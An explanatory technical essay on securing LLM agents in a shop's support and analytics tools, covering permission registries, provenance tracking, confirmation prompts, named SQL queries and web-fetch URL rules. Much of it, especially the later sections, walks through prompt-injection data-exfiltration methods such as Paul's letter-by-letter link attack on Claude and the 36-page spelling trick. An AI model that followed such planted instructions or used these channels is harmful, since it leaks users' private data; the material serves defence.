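In the adaptive test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed only the legitimate ones. Knowing the reasons didn't help this attacker, so the vague refusals *KAIJU* recommends probably add little protection when the rule is an exact list.

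ScopeGate also wrongly denied none of 10 legitimate calls. If those calls were a random sample, the formula used for the 48 attacks would give an upper bound of about 26% on the wrongful denial rate, so a shop should test a gate like this on its own ordinary refunds before relying on it.

### A permitted item that the user didn't mean

These tests count a call as unauthorized only if it breaks the policy. Planted text can also steer the model to a resource that the user is allowed to use but didn't choose. Suppose the first payment for order 1182, `pay_1`, was on the customer's own card, and the duplicate, `pay_2`, was on her employer's. She wants the money herself, so her letter contains an instruction that makes the model refund `pay_1`. Both rows permit refunds and the amounts are the same, so every check in the resolver passes.

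Siu and colleagues explain why better permissions can't settle this. Two runs can produce the same call even though one follows the clerk's instruction and the other follows an instruction in the letter. Telling them apart on the server would require information about which piece of text the model acted on, and nobody can reliably read that from a neural network.

One approach to the problem is to track where each argument came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of a web page emailed to the boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should never determine the recipient. The paper's monitor, PACT, labels each value with its source and each argument with its role, then blocks values from untrusted sources in arguments that control where an action is directed. In the shop, a letter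 could supply text for a note on the order but not the amount of a refund.

Tracking a value's source reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, PACT stopped every attack on the three strongest models tested. With GPT-4o mini, however, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 46.4%. Part of the loss comes from mislabelled values, since the automatic version identified a value's source correctly only 77.4% of the time on 20 real MCP tools.

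Even perfect labels wouldn't help with the two cards, because both `pay_1` and `pay_2` came from the shop's own payments report, a trusted source. The letter influenced the choice between them but supplied neither value.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tests this weakness with 50 cases in which a wrong value came from trusted material. In one, the user asks to send something to their manager, but the call names the legal team, whose address is in the same company directory. A check on the value's source allowed all 50 calls. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with the user's request. It blocked all 50 and allowed 50 legitimate calls.

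That result depends on knowing what the user wanted, and in this test the researchers gave IntentFlow a correct record of the intended values. A stricter check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also stopped all 50 attacks but rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate calls, because people write "my manager" instead of an address.

ToolFence has a similar strength and limit. A separate model reads the user's request before any outside text arrives and locks in the values it finds there. If a user asks for product P17 and a planted search result promotes P99, the call for P99 fails. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. But the clerk asked for "the duplicate", which isn't an identifier. ToolFence can require such a value to come from a particular tool's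 output, but the payments report contains both identifiers, so either would pass.

### Asking the clerk

The clerk does know which payment to refund, so the shop could ask the clerk to confirm it. Asking can recover legitimate calls that a strict check would block. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, IntentFlow allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests because it couldn't establish the intended destination of the others. When it asked the user instead of blocking, 28 went through and all 30 attacks still failed. The test assumed that the user always answers correctly.

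Real users are much less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

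Users seem to pay more attention when they are asked fewer, more meaningful questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though many of these users may prefer a different approach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these reports, the user had turned off approval, often because there were so many prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

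What the prompt shows can be tested directly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's stated rules. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| The prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
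| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the improvement from the first row to the last is large. Even with the best interface, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also knew their task was to review requests, and half of the requests were bad, so a busy clerk who rarely sees an attack would probably do worse.

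In the shop, showing the exact arguments alone wouldn't help much, because `pay_1` means nothing to the clerk. The server should write the confirmation prompt from the registry and the payment record, for example: "Refund $45.00 to the customer's card ending 4417? The other payment was on a card ending 9020." The model shouldn't write any of it, because a letter that can change the model's choice can also change how it describes that choice. Hossain and colleagues follow the same rule and show the recorded action instead of the agent's account of it.

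The approval must also apply to one exact call. IntentFlow computes a hash (a short value derived from the data) of the approved tool and arguments, then computes it again just before running the tool. If the two hashes differ, the tool does not run. The clerk's answer should go straight from the application to the server, because the model could make up an approval if it were responsible for passing the answer on.

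Tracking and confirmation suit different arguments. Tracking would add little for `payment_id`, because the registry already rejects any identifier that the server didn't issue. It's more useful for values the model still writes freely, such as the amount. Confirmation suits the choice between two permitted payments, because only the clerk has the missing information. Refunds are rare enough in a single conversation that one well-written question shouldn't wear the clerk out. Asking before reading each document would, and the clerk is allowed to read everything in the open case anyway.

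The shop can often do better than a prompt by having the clerk choose the payment first. If the order page shows both payments with a button beside each, the clerk clicks the duplicate and the server records the choice. `refund_payment` then needs no payment identifier, so the letter can't influence which payment is refunded. The clerk has to pick the right payment instead of noticing a wrong one, and noticing is the task people did so badly in Anthropic's study.

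## Replacing query text with named queries

A named query is a database query that a developer writes and tests in advance. The model calls it by an identifier, such as `rep_3`, and supplies only typed values. To replace a `run_sql` tool with named queries, the shop has to find out which queries it needs and decide what happens when a clerk asks a question that none of them covers.

### Finding out what people ask

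The old tool's log is the best place to start. A developer replaces every number, date and piece of quoted text in the logged SQL with a placeholder, groups the queries that are now identical, and counts each group. For example, requests for the payments on order 1182 and on order 1190 fall into the same group. The developer has to merge some groups by hand, because two queries can be written differently and still return the same rows.

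It's hard to predict how many groups there will be. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) grouped 20,489 queries, mostly from public benchmarks, into templates. They found that 605 templates, 13% of the total, covered 70% of the queries, but covering 90% took 2,565. This suggests that a few kinds of query are very common and a great many are rare. The counts can't be used to estimate how many named queries one organization should write, because the queries came from 376 databases and the templates leave out table and column names, so a single template can correspond to many named queries.

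Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025) offer a better guide in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*. They keep the table and column names and remove only the values. They examined the questions that executives at a large bank sent to its database team, and estimate that more than half would have matched the query for an earlier question. Another 30% needed a query that occurred only once, so no collection of past queries would have covered them. Support clerks probably ask a narrower range of questions than bank executives, but the shop should check this in its own log.

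A developer then writes one query for each common group, and a second person reviews it. The reviewer should check the query's meaning as well as its safety. For example, a query for late orders might select orders with no delivery date and a promised date that has passed. Cancelled orders have no delivery date either, so they would stay on the list forever. A model that writes its own SQL may handle this correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the next, but someone only has to fix a named query once.

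### Orders delayed by more than N days

Suppose the clerk has order 1182 open and asks whether the same customer is waiting for anything else that is more than five days late. The shop's catalogue contains this entry:

```
name: delayed_orders
version: 3
description: >
  Lists this customer's undelivered orders that are more than
  min_days calendar days late. Leaves out cancelled orders.
sql: >
  SELECT order_id, promised_on, CURRENT_DATE - promised_on AS days_late
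  FROM orders
  WHERE customer_id = $1
    AND delivered_on IS NULL
    AND cancelled_on IS NULL
    AND CURRENT_DATE - promised_on > $2
  ORDER BY promised_on
  LIMIT 50
values:
  $1: customer_id, integer, from the open case
  $2: min_days, integer from 1 to 90, from the model
```

When the clerk opened the case, the server added a registry row that links `rep_4` to this entry for this clerk and conversation. The model sees the identifier, the description, and the permitted range for `min_days`. It doesn't see the SQL or the customer's number. It writes:

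```
{
  "id": "call_05",
  "name": "run_report",
  "input": { "report_id": "rep_4", "values": { "min_days": 5 } }
}
```

The resolver looks up the row, checks the clerk's permissions, and confirms that 5 is a whole number within the range. It gets the customer's number, 40217, from the open case. The database then runs the equivalent of this query:

```
SELECT order_id, promised_on, CURRENT_DATE - promised_on AS days_late
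FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 40217
  AND delivered_on IS NULL
  AND cancelled_on IS NULL
  AND CURRENT_DATE - promised_on > 5
ORDER BY promised_on
LIMIT 50
```

If a planted instruction makes the model ask about someone else, the call might contain these values:

```
"values": { "min_days": 5, "customer_id": 40218 }
```

The server rejects the call because the entry accepts only `min_days` from the model. It would also reject a `min_days` value of "five", 0 or 400. Without the lower limit, a value of −365 would make the report include orders that aren't due for months, which is probably every open order the customer has.

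### How the database keeps values out of the query text

The server never pastes the 5 into the SQL. It binds the value to a placeholder:

1. The server sends the database the query text, with `$1` and `$2` still in it.
2. The database parses the text, checks that the table and columns exist, and works out what type each placeholder must have.
3. The server sends the two values separately.
4. The database converts each value to the expected type, and returns an error if it can't.
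5. The database runs the query it has already parsed, using the values wherever the placeholders were.

By the third step, the database has finished reading commands, so a value that arrives then can't add another command. MITRE's *MID 072* explains the protection the same way. If a placeholder stands for a customer's name and someone supplies a piece of SQL, the database looks for a customer whose name is that entire string. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives an example of this.

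Binding protects only the structure of the query. It doesn't prevent a caller from substituting order number 1183 for 1182, so the ranges and the resolver's permission checks are still necessary.

Models also choose wrong values when nobody is attacking. In a system built by Jivani and colleagues, the model only fills in the values in a fixed template, and wrong values caused most of the remaining errors. In one case, the question gave an account number of 3 and a total of 3,539, and the model used 3,539 for both. The shop can make such mistakes easier to notice by putting the values in the result's heading, such as "Orders more than 5 days late".

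### Table names, columns and sort order

A placeholder can't stand for a table or column name, because the database needs those names in the second step to check whether the columns exist, what types they have, and whether the account may read them.

Sort order has the same problem, though the failure may be less obvious. If a developer writes `ORDER BY $3` and binds the text `promised_on`, PostgreSQL treats it as text that is the same for every row, so the query runs but the rows come back in no particular order. The keywords `ASC` (ascending) and `DESC` (descending) are part of the query's grammar and can't be bound as values.

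For these parts, the model should choose from a fixed list, and the server should supply the SQL:

```
SORT_ORDERS = {
    "longest_delay_first": "promised_on ASC",
    "newest_order_first":  "ordered_on DESC",
}
order_by = SORT_ORDERS[values["sort"]]   # an unknown name is an error
```

The server adds text to the query here, but a developer wrote all of it. OWASP recommends this kind of mapping and calls user-supplied table names "a symptom of poor design". If the model seems to need a choice of tables, the shop probably needs two named queries.

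### Google's MCP Toolbox

MCP Toolbox for Databases is an open-source server that lets developers define tools much like the catalogue entry above. Google (2026) released the first stable version, 1.0.0, in April. According to Google's *Tools*, a definition contains SQL with numbered placeholders, a description for the model, and a list of parameters. A developer can give a parameter a list of allowed values or, for a number, a minimum and maximum.

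These limits are optional, and the documentation's example leaves them out. It describes a flight number to the model as one to four digits but declares it as a string, so the server doesn't enforce the description and would accept a string of any length. This doesn't allow SQL injection, because the query binds the value.

The Toolbox can fill in a user's identity from the login token, so the model can't supply it. This works if customers use the shop's assistant themselves. When a clerk uses it, the token identifies the clerk, so the shop still needs its own code to get the customer's identity from the open case.

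Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* has "template parameters" for table and column names, which it inserts into the SQL before the database parses it. Google warns that these parameters are prone to SQL injection and recommends a list of allowed values. The Toolbox also includes ready-made tools that run any SQL the model writes. Google presents ready-made tools as an aid to development and custom ones as the choice for production.

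A developer can group tools into sets so that an assistant sees only some of them. Google (2026) released version 1.3.0 in May, and the release notes list a fix that enforces set boundaries when a tool is called. This suggests that earlier versions would run a tool from outside the set if the caller knew its name, so a team that depends on these sets should not use an older version.

### GraphQL's trusted documents

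GraphQL is a query language for web APIs in which the client lists the fields it wants. Since clients can write intrusive queries or ones that take a lot of computing power, developers often restrict an API to queries from their own apps. GraphQL's *Security* describes a method in which developers submit an app's queries to the server when they build the app. The server stores each query under an identifier, usually a hash of its text. The app later sends the identifier in place of the query, and the server runs only queries it has stored.

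GraphQL.js' *Going to Production* adds that the server must also reject requests without an identifier, since otherwise clients could still send their own queries. It also cautions against confusing trusted documents with automatic persisted queries, which look almost the same. With automatic persisted queries, a client that sends an unknown hash can then send the full query text, which the server stores and runs. This saves bandwidth but offers no protection, because the caller decides what the identifier stands for, as with a `register_document(url)` tool.

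If a query's identifier is a hash of its text, any edit changes the identifier, so the log records exactly which text ran. The shop's `delayed_orders` entry has a version number for the same purpose. If version 4 counts working days instead of calendar days, a reviewer can tell from the version number which definition produced an old answer.

Many GraphQL clients and servers support trusted documents, and work on a standard is under way. Apollo GraphQL's *Define MCP Tools* explains how to turn these stored operations into tools for language models. It also describes letting the model read the API's schema and work out the available operations itself. A reviewer should find out which option a server uses. GraphQL's *Trusted documents* recommends code review even for stored operations, because the team's own developers can still write a wrong query.

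### Semantic layers

A semantic layer lets the model combine approved parts instead of choosing a complete query. Developers define measures (such as the number of late orders), dimensions to group them by (such as region or month), and the ways tables can be joined. The model chooses a measure, some dimensions and filters, and ordinary software compiles these into SQL. With 10 measures and 8 dimensions, of which a request can use up to two, the model can ask for

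$$10 \times \left(1 + 8 + \binom{8}{2}\right) = 370$$

different reports before anyone adds a filter. Developers would not want to write 370 named queries.

Some products called semantic layers don't enforce anything, however. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, distinguish layers that compile the SQL from documents that explain the data to a model, which then writes its own SQL. Adding such a document raised the accuracy of three models on 100 questions from between 45% and 51% to about 68%, but a planted instruction can still make the model write any query.

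*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reports higher accuracy when a layer compiles the SQL than when the model writes it. Ganz and Perigaud, who work for dbt Labs, which makes the layer, asked 11 questions about an insurance database 20 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.2% of the time with the layer and 90.0% when it wrote SQL. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 100% and 84.1%. At first, 3 of the 11 questions needed joins that the layer couldn't express, and it answered none of them. A model then added tables designed to cover all 11 questions, so the layer's high scores are best read as accuracy on questions that someone has prepared for.

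Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how the two methods fail. Their layer returns an error when a question is outside its scope, whereas a model that writes SQL may return a believable wrong number. But Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied an agent whose layer could follow only one join at a time. In one task it couldn't connect two sets of data, so it dropped a filter without reporting an error. A shop should test for this before relying on a layer, because a total for all customers can easily be mistaken for one customer's total.

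### When no query fits the question

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers can't predict everything people will ask. The bank's one-off questions and the limited scope of semantic layers both support this objection.

The case for letting models write SQL is also getting stronger. Khoeurn and colleagues tested an agent that wrote the final SQL itself, comparing its normal setup, in which it had to use the layer's compiler to discover table and column names, with one in which it could look them up. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lookup raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4% on one group of tasks and from 64.8% to 83.1% on another. By February 2026, the original agent had reached 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a demanding benchmark based on business databases. These tests measured accuracy without attackers, so they don't weaken the security argument against a free-form SQL tool, but they do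 suggest that a shop loses something valuable when it removes one.

Named queries still seem like the better choice for the support assistant, because clerks mostly need the same few facts about an order, the assistant reads letters from strangers, and a wrong answer can lead to a refund. When no query fits, the assistant should tell the clerk, and the server should log the question so that a developer can add a query if the same question keeps coming up.

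The model should be able to decline when no stored query fits. In tests by Jivani and colleagues, a separate model matched each question to a stored template. On the harder benchmark, it correctly rejected 89% of the questions that had no match and assigned the rest to a wrong template. These errors lowered accuracy on unmatched questions by 3 to 7 percentage points, though accuracy on matched questions rose from about 60% to almost 90%. The shop should test its assistant with questions that sound like a match for an existing report but aren't, such as "Which orders will be late next week?" for `delayed_orders`.

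### Letting analysts use model-written SQL

The shop's analysts have different needs, because much of their work is asking new questions. Ganz and Perigaud recommend model-written SQL for exploration and a semantic layer for figures that have to be right. The shop can give analysts a separate assistant that writes SQL but has no tools for issuing refunds or contacting outsiders. It can also have the database limit what the SQL can do.

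| Layer | What it enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted views | Which tables and columns a query can read | Every row in those columns |
| Row-level security | Which rows this analyst can read | Planted text in those rows |
| Low-privilege account | No changes to data, no file access, no other tables | Misuse of data the account may read |
| Read-only copy | No load on the live database and no changes to it | The copy contains the same private data |
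| Timeout | How long one query can run | Many short queries |
| Row cap | How many rows come back | A single row that summarizes a whole table |

OWASP recommends creating a view that shows only the necessary columns and giving the account access to the view but not to the underlying table. For the analysts, the view of orders could leave out names, addresses and delivery notes. Leaving out the notes also removes one place where a customer can plant text.

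Row-level security adds a condition to every query on a table, for example that the order's region must match the analyst's. The database applies this condition however the SQL is written, but it must identify the analyst to do so. Web applications often use one database account for all users and store the current user's name in a connection setting. The model's SQL can change that setting, so each analyst needs a separate database login.

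Views can also bypass row-level security. By default, PostgreSQL checks access to the underlying table as the view's owner, and a table's owner is normally exempt from its row rules. If one account owns both, an analyst who queries the view sees every row. The view should belong to a separate account that is subject to those rules. The simplest test is to log in as two analysts from different regions and compare the results.

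The SQL should also be unable to override the limits on data changes and running time. A database account with no permission to change data is a stronger boundary than a read-only connection. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that sets its connection to read-only and calls this "a hard boundary", but in the flaw that Datadog described, SQL could escape a read-only transaction by ending it. A PostgreSQL user can also change the time limit for their own connection, so the server should time queries itself and cancel those that run too long.

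The same system returns at most 50 rows by default. This keeps large results out of the conversation, but it does little to protect privacy, because a SQL query can join thousands of values into one long string in a single row. The database may also have to read a whole table to produce that row.

Text planted in the database is still a risk if query results go back to the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which the model writes the query but never reads the data, so an instruction stored in the database can't influence any model. The shop could send the results straight to the analyst's screen. The analyst would lose the model's help with interpreting them, which may be acceptable for tables and charts.

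### How two permitted totals reveal one person's value

Some people may see totals but not individual records. Suppose the shop lets a marketing analyst see customers' spending only as totals over at least three people. Four customers live in one small town:

| Customer | Joined | Spent this year |
|---|---|---|
| A | January | $310 |
| B | January | $260 |
| C | February | $320 |
| D | April | $240 |

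The analyst can't see this table. He asks for the total for the town and gets $1,130 for four customers. He then asks for the total for those who joined before March and gets $890 for three customers. Both requests follow the rule, but

$$1130 - 890 = 240$$

is what D spent. Anyone who knows which customer joined in April now knows how much she spent.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes a rule of this kind, in which the database drops any row of a public result that draws on fewer than three people. The rule applies to each row separately, so it would allow both totals. A higher minimum doesn't solve the problem, because an analyst can subtract a total over 10 people from a total over 11.

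Named queries can leak in the same way. A report might give the total value of all orders more than N days late. If exactly one order is 13 days late, the totals for N = 12 and N = 13 differ by the value of that order. The shop can reduce the risk by accepting only 7, 14 and 30 for N, although two of those totals could still differ by a single order. Fixed groups that don't overlap, such as regions, are safer. But if the shop hides the total for one small region and publishes the others and the grand total, anyone can find the hidden total by subtraction.

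Another approach is to add random noise to each total. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists differential privacy, a formal version of this idea, among the methods that database researchers have developed for releasing totals. It limits how much all the published results together can reveal about any one person. If the noise in each total is independent and has a standard deviation of $100, the noise in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of

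$$\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2} \approx 141$$

dollars, so the analyst can't tell whether D spent $240 or $100. But if he can ask for each total 100 times and average the answers, this falls to about $14. The server therefore has to return the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a query, and limit how many different totals it releases about the same people.

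## Giving the model access to the open web

A registry works for the support assistant because the shop knows which letters, payments and reports exist. Nobody can make such a list for the web. Suppose a clerk asks whether a kettle's manufacturer has announced a recall. The answer may be on a page that no one at the shop has opened, so no developer could have registered it.

An intermediate option between a registry and an unrestricted `fetch_url` tool is to let the model request any address but have the server open only those the model didn't compose. The address must already have appeared elsewhere, such as in the clerk's message, a list of search results or an index of public pages. If a planted instruction makes the model add a customer's payments to an address, the server refuses to open it because that address hasn't appeared before.

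Anthropic and OpenAI both use this method, but they accept addresses from different places.

### Anthropic's rule: addresses already in the conversation

Anthropic offers developers a `web_fetch` tool, which runs on Anthropic's servers and returns the text of a web page or PDF. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only URLs that have appeared in a user's message, the result of a tool the developer runs, or the result of an earlier web search or fetch. URLs can't be longer than 250 characters.

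This rule depends on who wrote the text in those places, which the tool can't determine. As Willison (2025) noted, user messages and tool results can include other people's text. If the shop's application pasted a customer's letter into the clerk's message, every link in the letter would count as an address from the user.

Tool results can also repeat text that Claude wrote. Suppose an assistant has a tool that runs code, and a planted instruction makes the model write code that prints a URL containing a customer's payments. The tool's result puts that URL in the conversation, so `web_fetch` can open it. An error message that quotes the model's input has the same effect, which is another reason for the resolver to return a fixed message.

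Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation, describes a newer setting for this problem, `url_sources`. It lets a developer switch off any of the three sources, or limit which tools' results count as a source by listing either the tools to exclude (`except`) or the tools to include (`only`). A tool added later counts as a source under `except` but not under `only`, so `only` is safer.

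The tool also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or API key, unless it also appears in the developer's standing instructions or the user's message. This may stop some secrets from being stolen, but it would miss a customer's name or order number because those don't look like keys.

Developers can set two other limits:

- `max_uses` limits the number of fetches in one turn, which is roughly one question from the user and all the work of answering it. Failed fetches count too. There is no default limit.
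- `allowed_domains` restricts the tool to listed sites, and `blocked_domains` excludes listed sites. A developer can use only one of them at a time. Anthropic includes subdomains automatically, so if a developer allows a hosting company's domain and the company gives each customer a subdomain, the tool can open an attacker's site there.

Even with these limits, Anthropic advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

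### OpenAI's rule: addresses a crawler has already seen

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a crawler that records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically opens an address, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, the page loads. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

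The reasoning is that an address that was public before the conversation and independently of it probably doesn't contain the user's private data. ChatGPT also accepts any address the user typed, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it insufficient. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A short list would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

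A server can fix the first problem by checking every redirect. The second is harder to avoid for a general assistant, whose users may want to read almost anything, but it hardly applies to a tool with a narrow purpose, such as one that reads letters from a single host. Users can also get used to OpenAI's warning if they often open pages that the crawler hasn't recorded.

The two rules give different results for some addresses:

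| Address | Anthropic's tool with default settings | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it and put a customer's data in it | Refused | Warning or block |
| The clerk typed it | Opened | Opened |
| A supplier published it an hour ago, and a search found it | Opened | Warning or block until the crawler records it |
| A page generated it as a link for this visit | Opened | Warning or block |
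| It has been public on an attacker's site for a year | Opened if it has appeared in the conversation | Opened |

Anthropic's rule works better for new pages, and OpenAI's protects better against a hostile page that creates links while the model is reading it. Neither rule blocks an attacker's established public pages.

### Numbered search results

A developer can also apply the registry idea to search. The server runs the search, stores the addresses, and gives the model a numbered list:

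```
1  Kettle recall notice          kettles.example
2  Product safety alerts         safety.example
3  Forum: faulty kettle switch   forum.example
```

The model then calls `open_result` with a number:

```
{
  "id": "call_08",
  "name": "open_result",
  "input": { "result": 2 }
}
```

The server looks up the second address for this conversation and opens it. As with other aliases, numbers shouldn't be reused, so a second search should continue from 4. If the clerk pastes an address into the chat, the application can register it directly from the clerk's input and number it too.

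Unlike the other two rules, using a number doesn't require the server to compare addresses, and a number has no room for private data. Under a rule based on seen addresses, the server has to decide whether the model's text matches a recorded address, and developers may want it to ignore small differences such as a trailing slash or an extra tracking value. If the comparison ignores too much, private data can fit into the ignored part.

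The model still writes the search query, and planted text can make it include private data in that query. The attacker normally can't read the search provider's records, but the shop may not want the provider to have customers' details either. A page's title or summary can also contain planted instructions, just as the subject line of a customer's letter can.

### How Ayush Paul got private facts out of Claude

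In July 2026, the programmer Ayush Paul showed that a model can leak data without composing a URL. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes an attack on the ordinary Claude chat assistant, which keeps a summary of what it has learned about the user and can search the user's earlier conversations.

Paul set up a website that logged every request. He first asked Claude to visit an address on the site that ended with his name, but `web_fetch` blocked the request because Claude would have had to compose the address. Paul then worked out that, at the time, `web_fetch` in the chat assistant could open an address from the user's message, from search results, or from a link on a page it had already fetched, and he could choose the links on his own site.

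He made a home page with a link for each letter of the alphabet and asked Claude to follow the first letter of his name. His log showed a request for `/a`. Next, he made the server generate a new page for every request, with links that were one character longer. The page at `/a` linked to `/aa`, `/ab` and so on. When he asked Claude to spell his name, the log filled up one letter at a time:

```
/a
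/ay
/ayu
/ayus
/ayush
```

The requests continued until the path contained his full name, with a hyphen for the space. Claude had chosen each address from links that the site offered and had composed none of them itself.

So far, Paul had openly asked for this. To make it work on an unsuspecting user, he needed to give Claude a reason to spell out private facts. Simple planted instructions were unreliable, and Claude treated a fake loyalty scheme as suspicious. He then built a coffee shop site with an imitation of the security check that many real sites use. The check required AI assistants to identify their user by following the letters before they could enter. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed this page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the same address would have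 seen nothing unusual.

The attack obtained Paul's name, employer and home town while the conversation looked normal. The blogger dyb adds in *The Read-Only Lie* that Paul had never told Claude his home town, and that Claude had inferred it from the name of a hackathon he attended in high school. Deleting sensitive statements from an assistant's memory may therefore not be enough, because a model can work out private facts from harmless ones.

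Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally and didn't pay him a bounty. It then stopped `web_fetch` from following links found in fetched pages. This blocks the method Paul used, but Claude can no longer move through a manual page by page unless the user or a search supplies each address.

Developers who use `web_fetch` through Anthropic's API shouldn't assume that they have the same protection. Anthropic still lists earlier fetch results among the sources that the API accepts by default. To allow only addresses from the user and from search, a developer can set:

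```
"url_sources": {
  "user_input": { "type": "all" },
  "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
  }
}
```

Numbering the links on each page would not have prevented Paul's attack, because Claude could still have spelled the same name by choosing link 1, then link 25, and so on. The server should number search results but not links it finds on a stranger's page, for the same reason it shouldn't register links from a customer's letter.

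dyb suggests a compromise in which the model can follow links only on sites that the user has approved for that conversation. This would stop a page from leading the model to an unfamiliar site, but it wouldn't help a user who wants to read about the coffee shop and approves its site.

### Rehberger's criticism of OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's rule would block most of the addresses in Paul's attack, because his server generated them during the conversation, so no crawler could have recorded them. Publishing them all in advance isn't practical, because there are about 206 trillion possible ten-character paths using a set of 27 characters.

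But an attacker can spell out any name with just 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, instead of a separate address for every name, as Rehberger points out in his post on Embrace The Red. In the planted text, the attacker tells the model which page stands for which character, and the model visits the pages in order. Anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already. An attacker could also publish thousands of pages and assign a whole word to each. Rehberger described the basic trick in 2023, and says that OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper on the new rule.

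A similar attack had already worked on ChatGPT. The January 2026 news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that *ZombieAgent*, from the security firm Radware, used a prepared address for each letter and digit. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails ChatGPT could open, and one test was whether the link appeared in a public index.

Rehberger proposes that the software could either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit doesn't produce a second request, or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either way, the attacker would see each of the 36 pages requested at most once, so the model couldn't use one page per letter to spell a name with repeated letters, such as "Anna".

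These fixes make the attack harder but don't stop an attacker who prepares more pages. If he publishes a separate set of 36 pages for each position in a 20-character message, he needs 720, and the model never has to visit one twice. The fixes also wouldn't have affected Paul's attack, in which every address was new.

Rehberger nevertheless considers OpenAI's rule a significant improvement. He still worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature. He had earlier found that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked a previous version of the check.

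### How much a series of choices can reveal

All of these attacks send information through choices, and it is possible to calculate a limit on how much. Suppose the model makes $k$ fetches and each goes to one of $N$ addresses. There are $N^k$ possible sequences of requests. Someone who sees the whole sequence can distinguish at most that many cases, so the sequence reveals at most

$$\log_2 (N^k) = k \log_2 N$$

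bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, each fetch carries up to 5.17 bits, and 20 fetches carry about 103. If the server forbids repeats, the model has 36 choices for the first fetch, 35 for the second, and so on down to 17 for the twentieth. The limit falls to

$$\log_2 (36 \times 35 \times \dots \times 17) = \log_2 \frac{36!}{16!} \approx 94$$

bits. Allowing only three fetches reduces it much further:

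| Addresses | Fetches | Repeats allowed | Most the sequence can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 20 | Yes | 103 bits |
| 36 | 20 | No | 94 bits |
| 720 | 20 | No | 189 bits |
| 36 | 3 | Yes | 16 bits |
| 4,096 | 3 | Yes | 36 bits |

The number of fetches, $k$, matters more than the number of addresses, $N$, because the limit grows in proportion to $k$ but only with the logarithm of $N$. To double the information each fetch carries, an attacker with 36 pages would need 1,296.

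For comparison, dyb estimates that Paul's attack took about 30 fetches from pages with 27 links each, which gives a limit of 143 bits.

A model limited to leaking 16 bits can't send out a long document, but it can still reveal a short secret. Three fetches, each to one of 36 addresses, can distinguish 46,656 cases, more than enough for the last four digits of a payment card. A single choice between two pages can reveal whether a particular person is a customer.

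The limit must also cover the whole conversation. Anthropic's `max_uses` applies to one turn, and planted text stays in the conversation after the turn ends. If a clerk asks ten questions and each allows three fetches, the model can make 30 fetches and reveal up to 155 bits.

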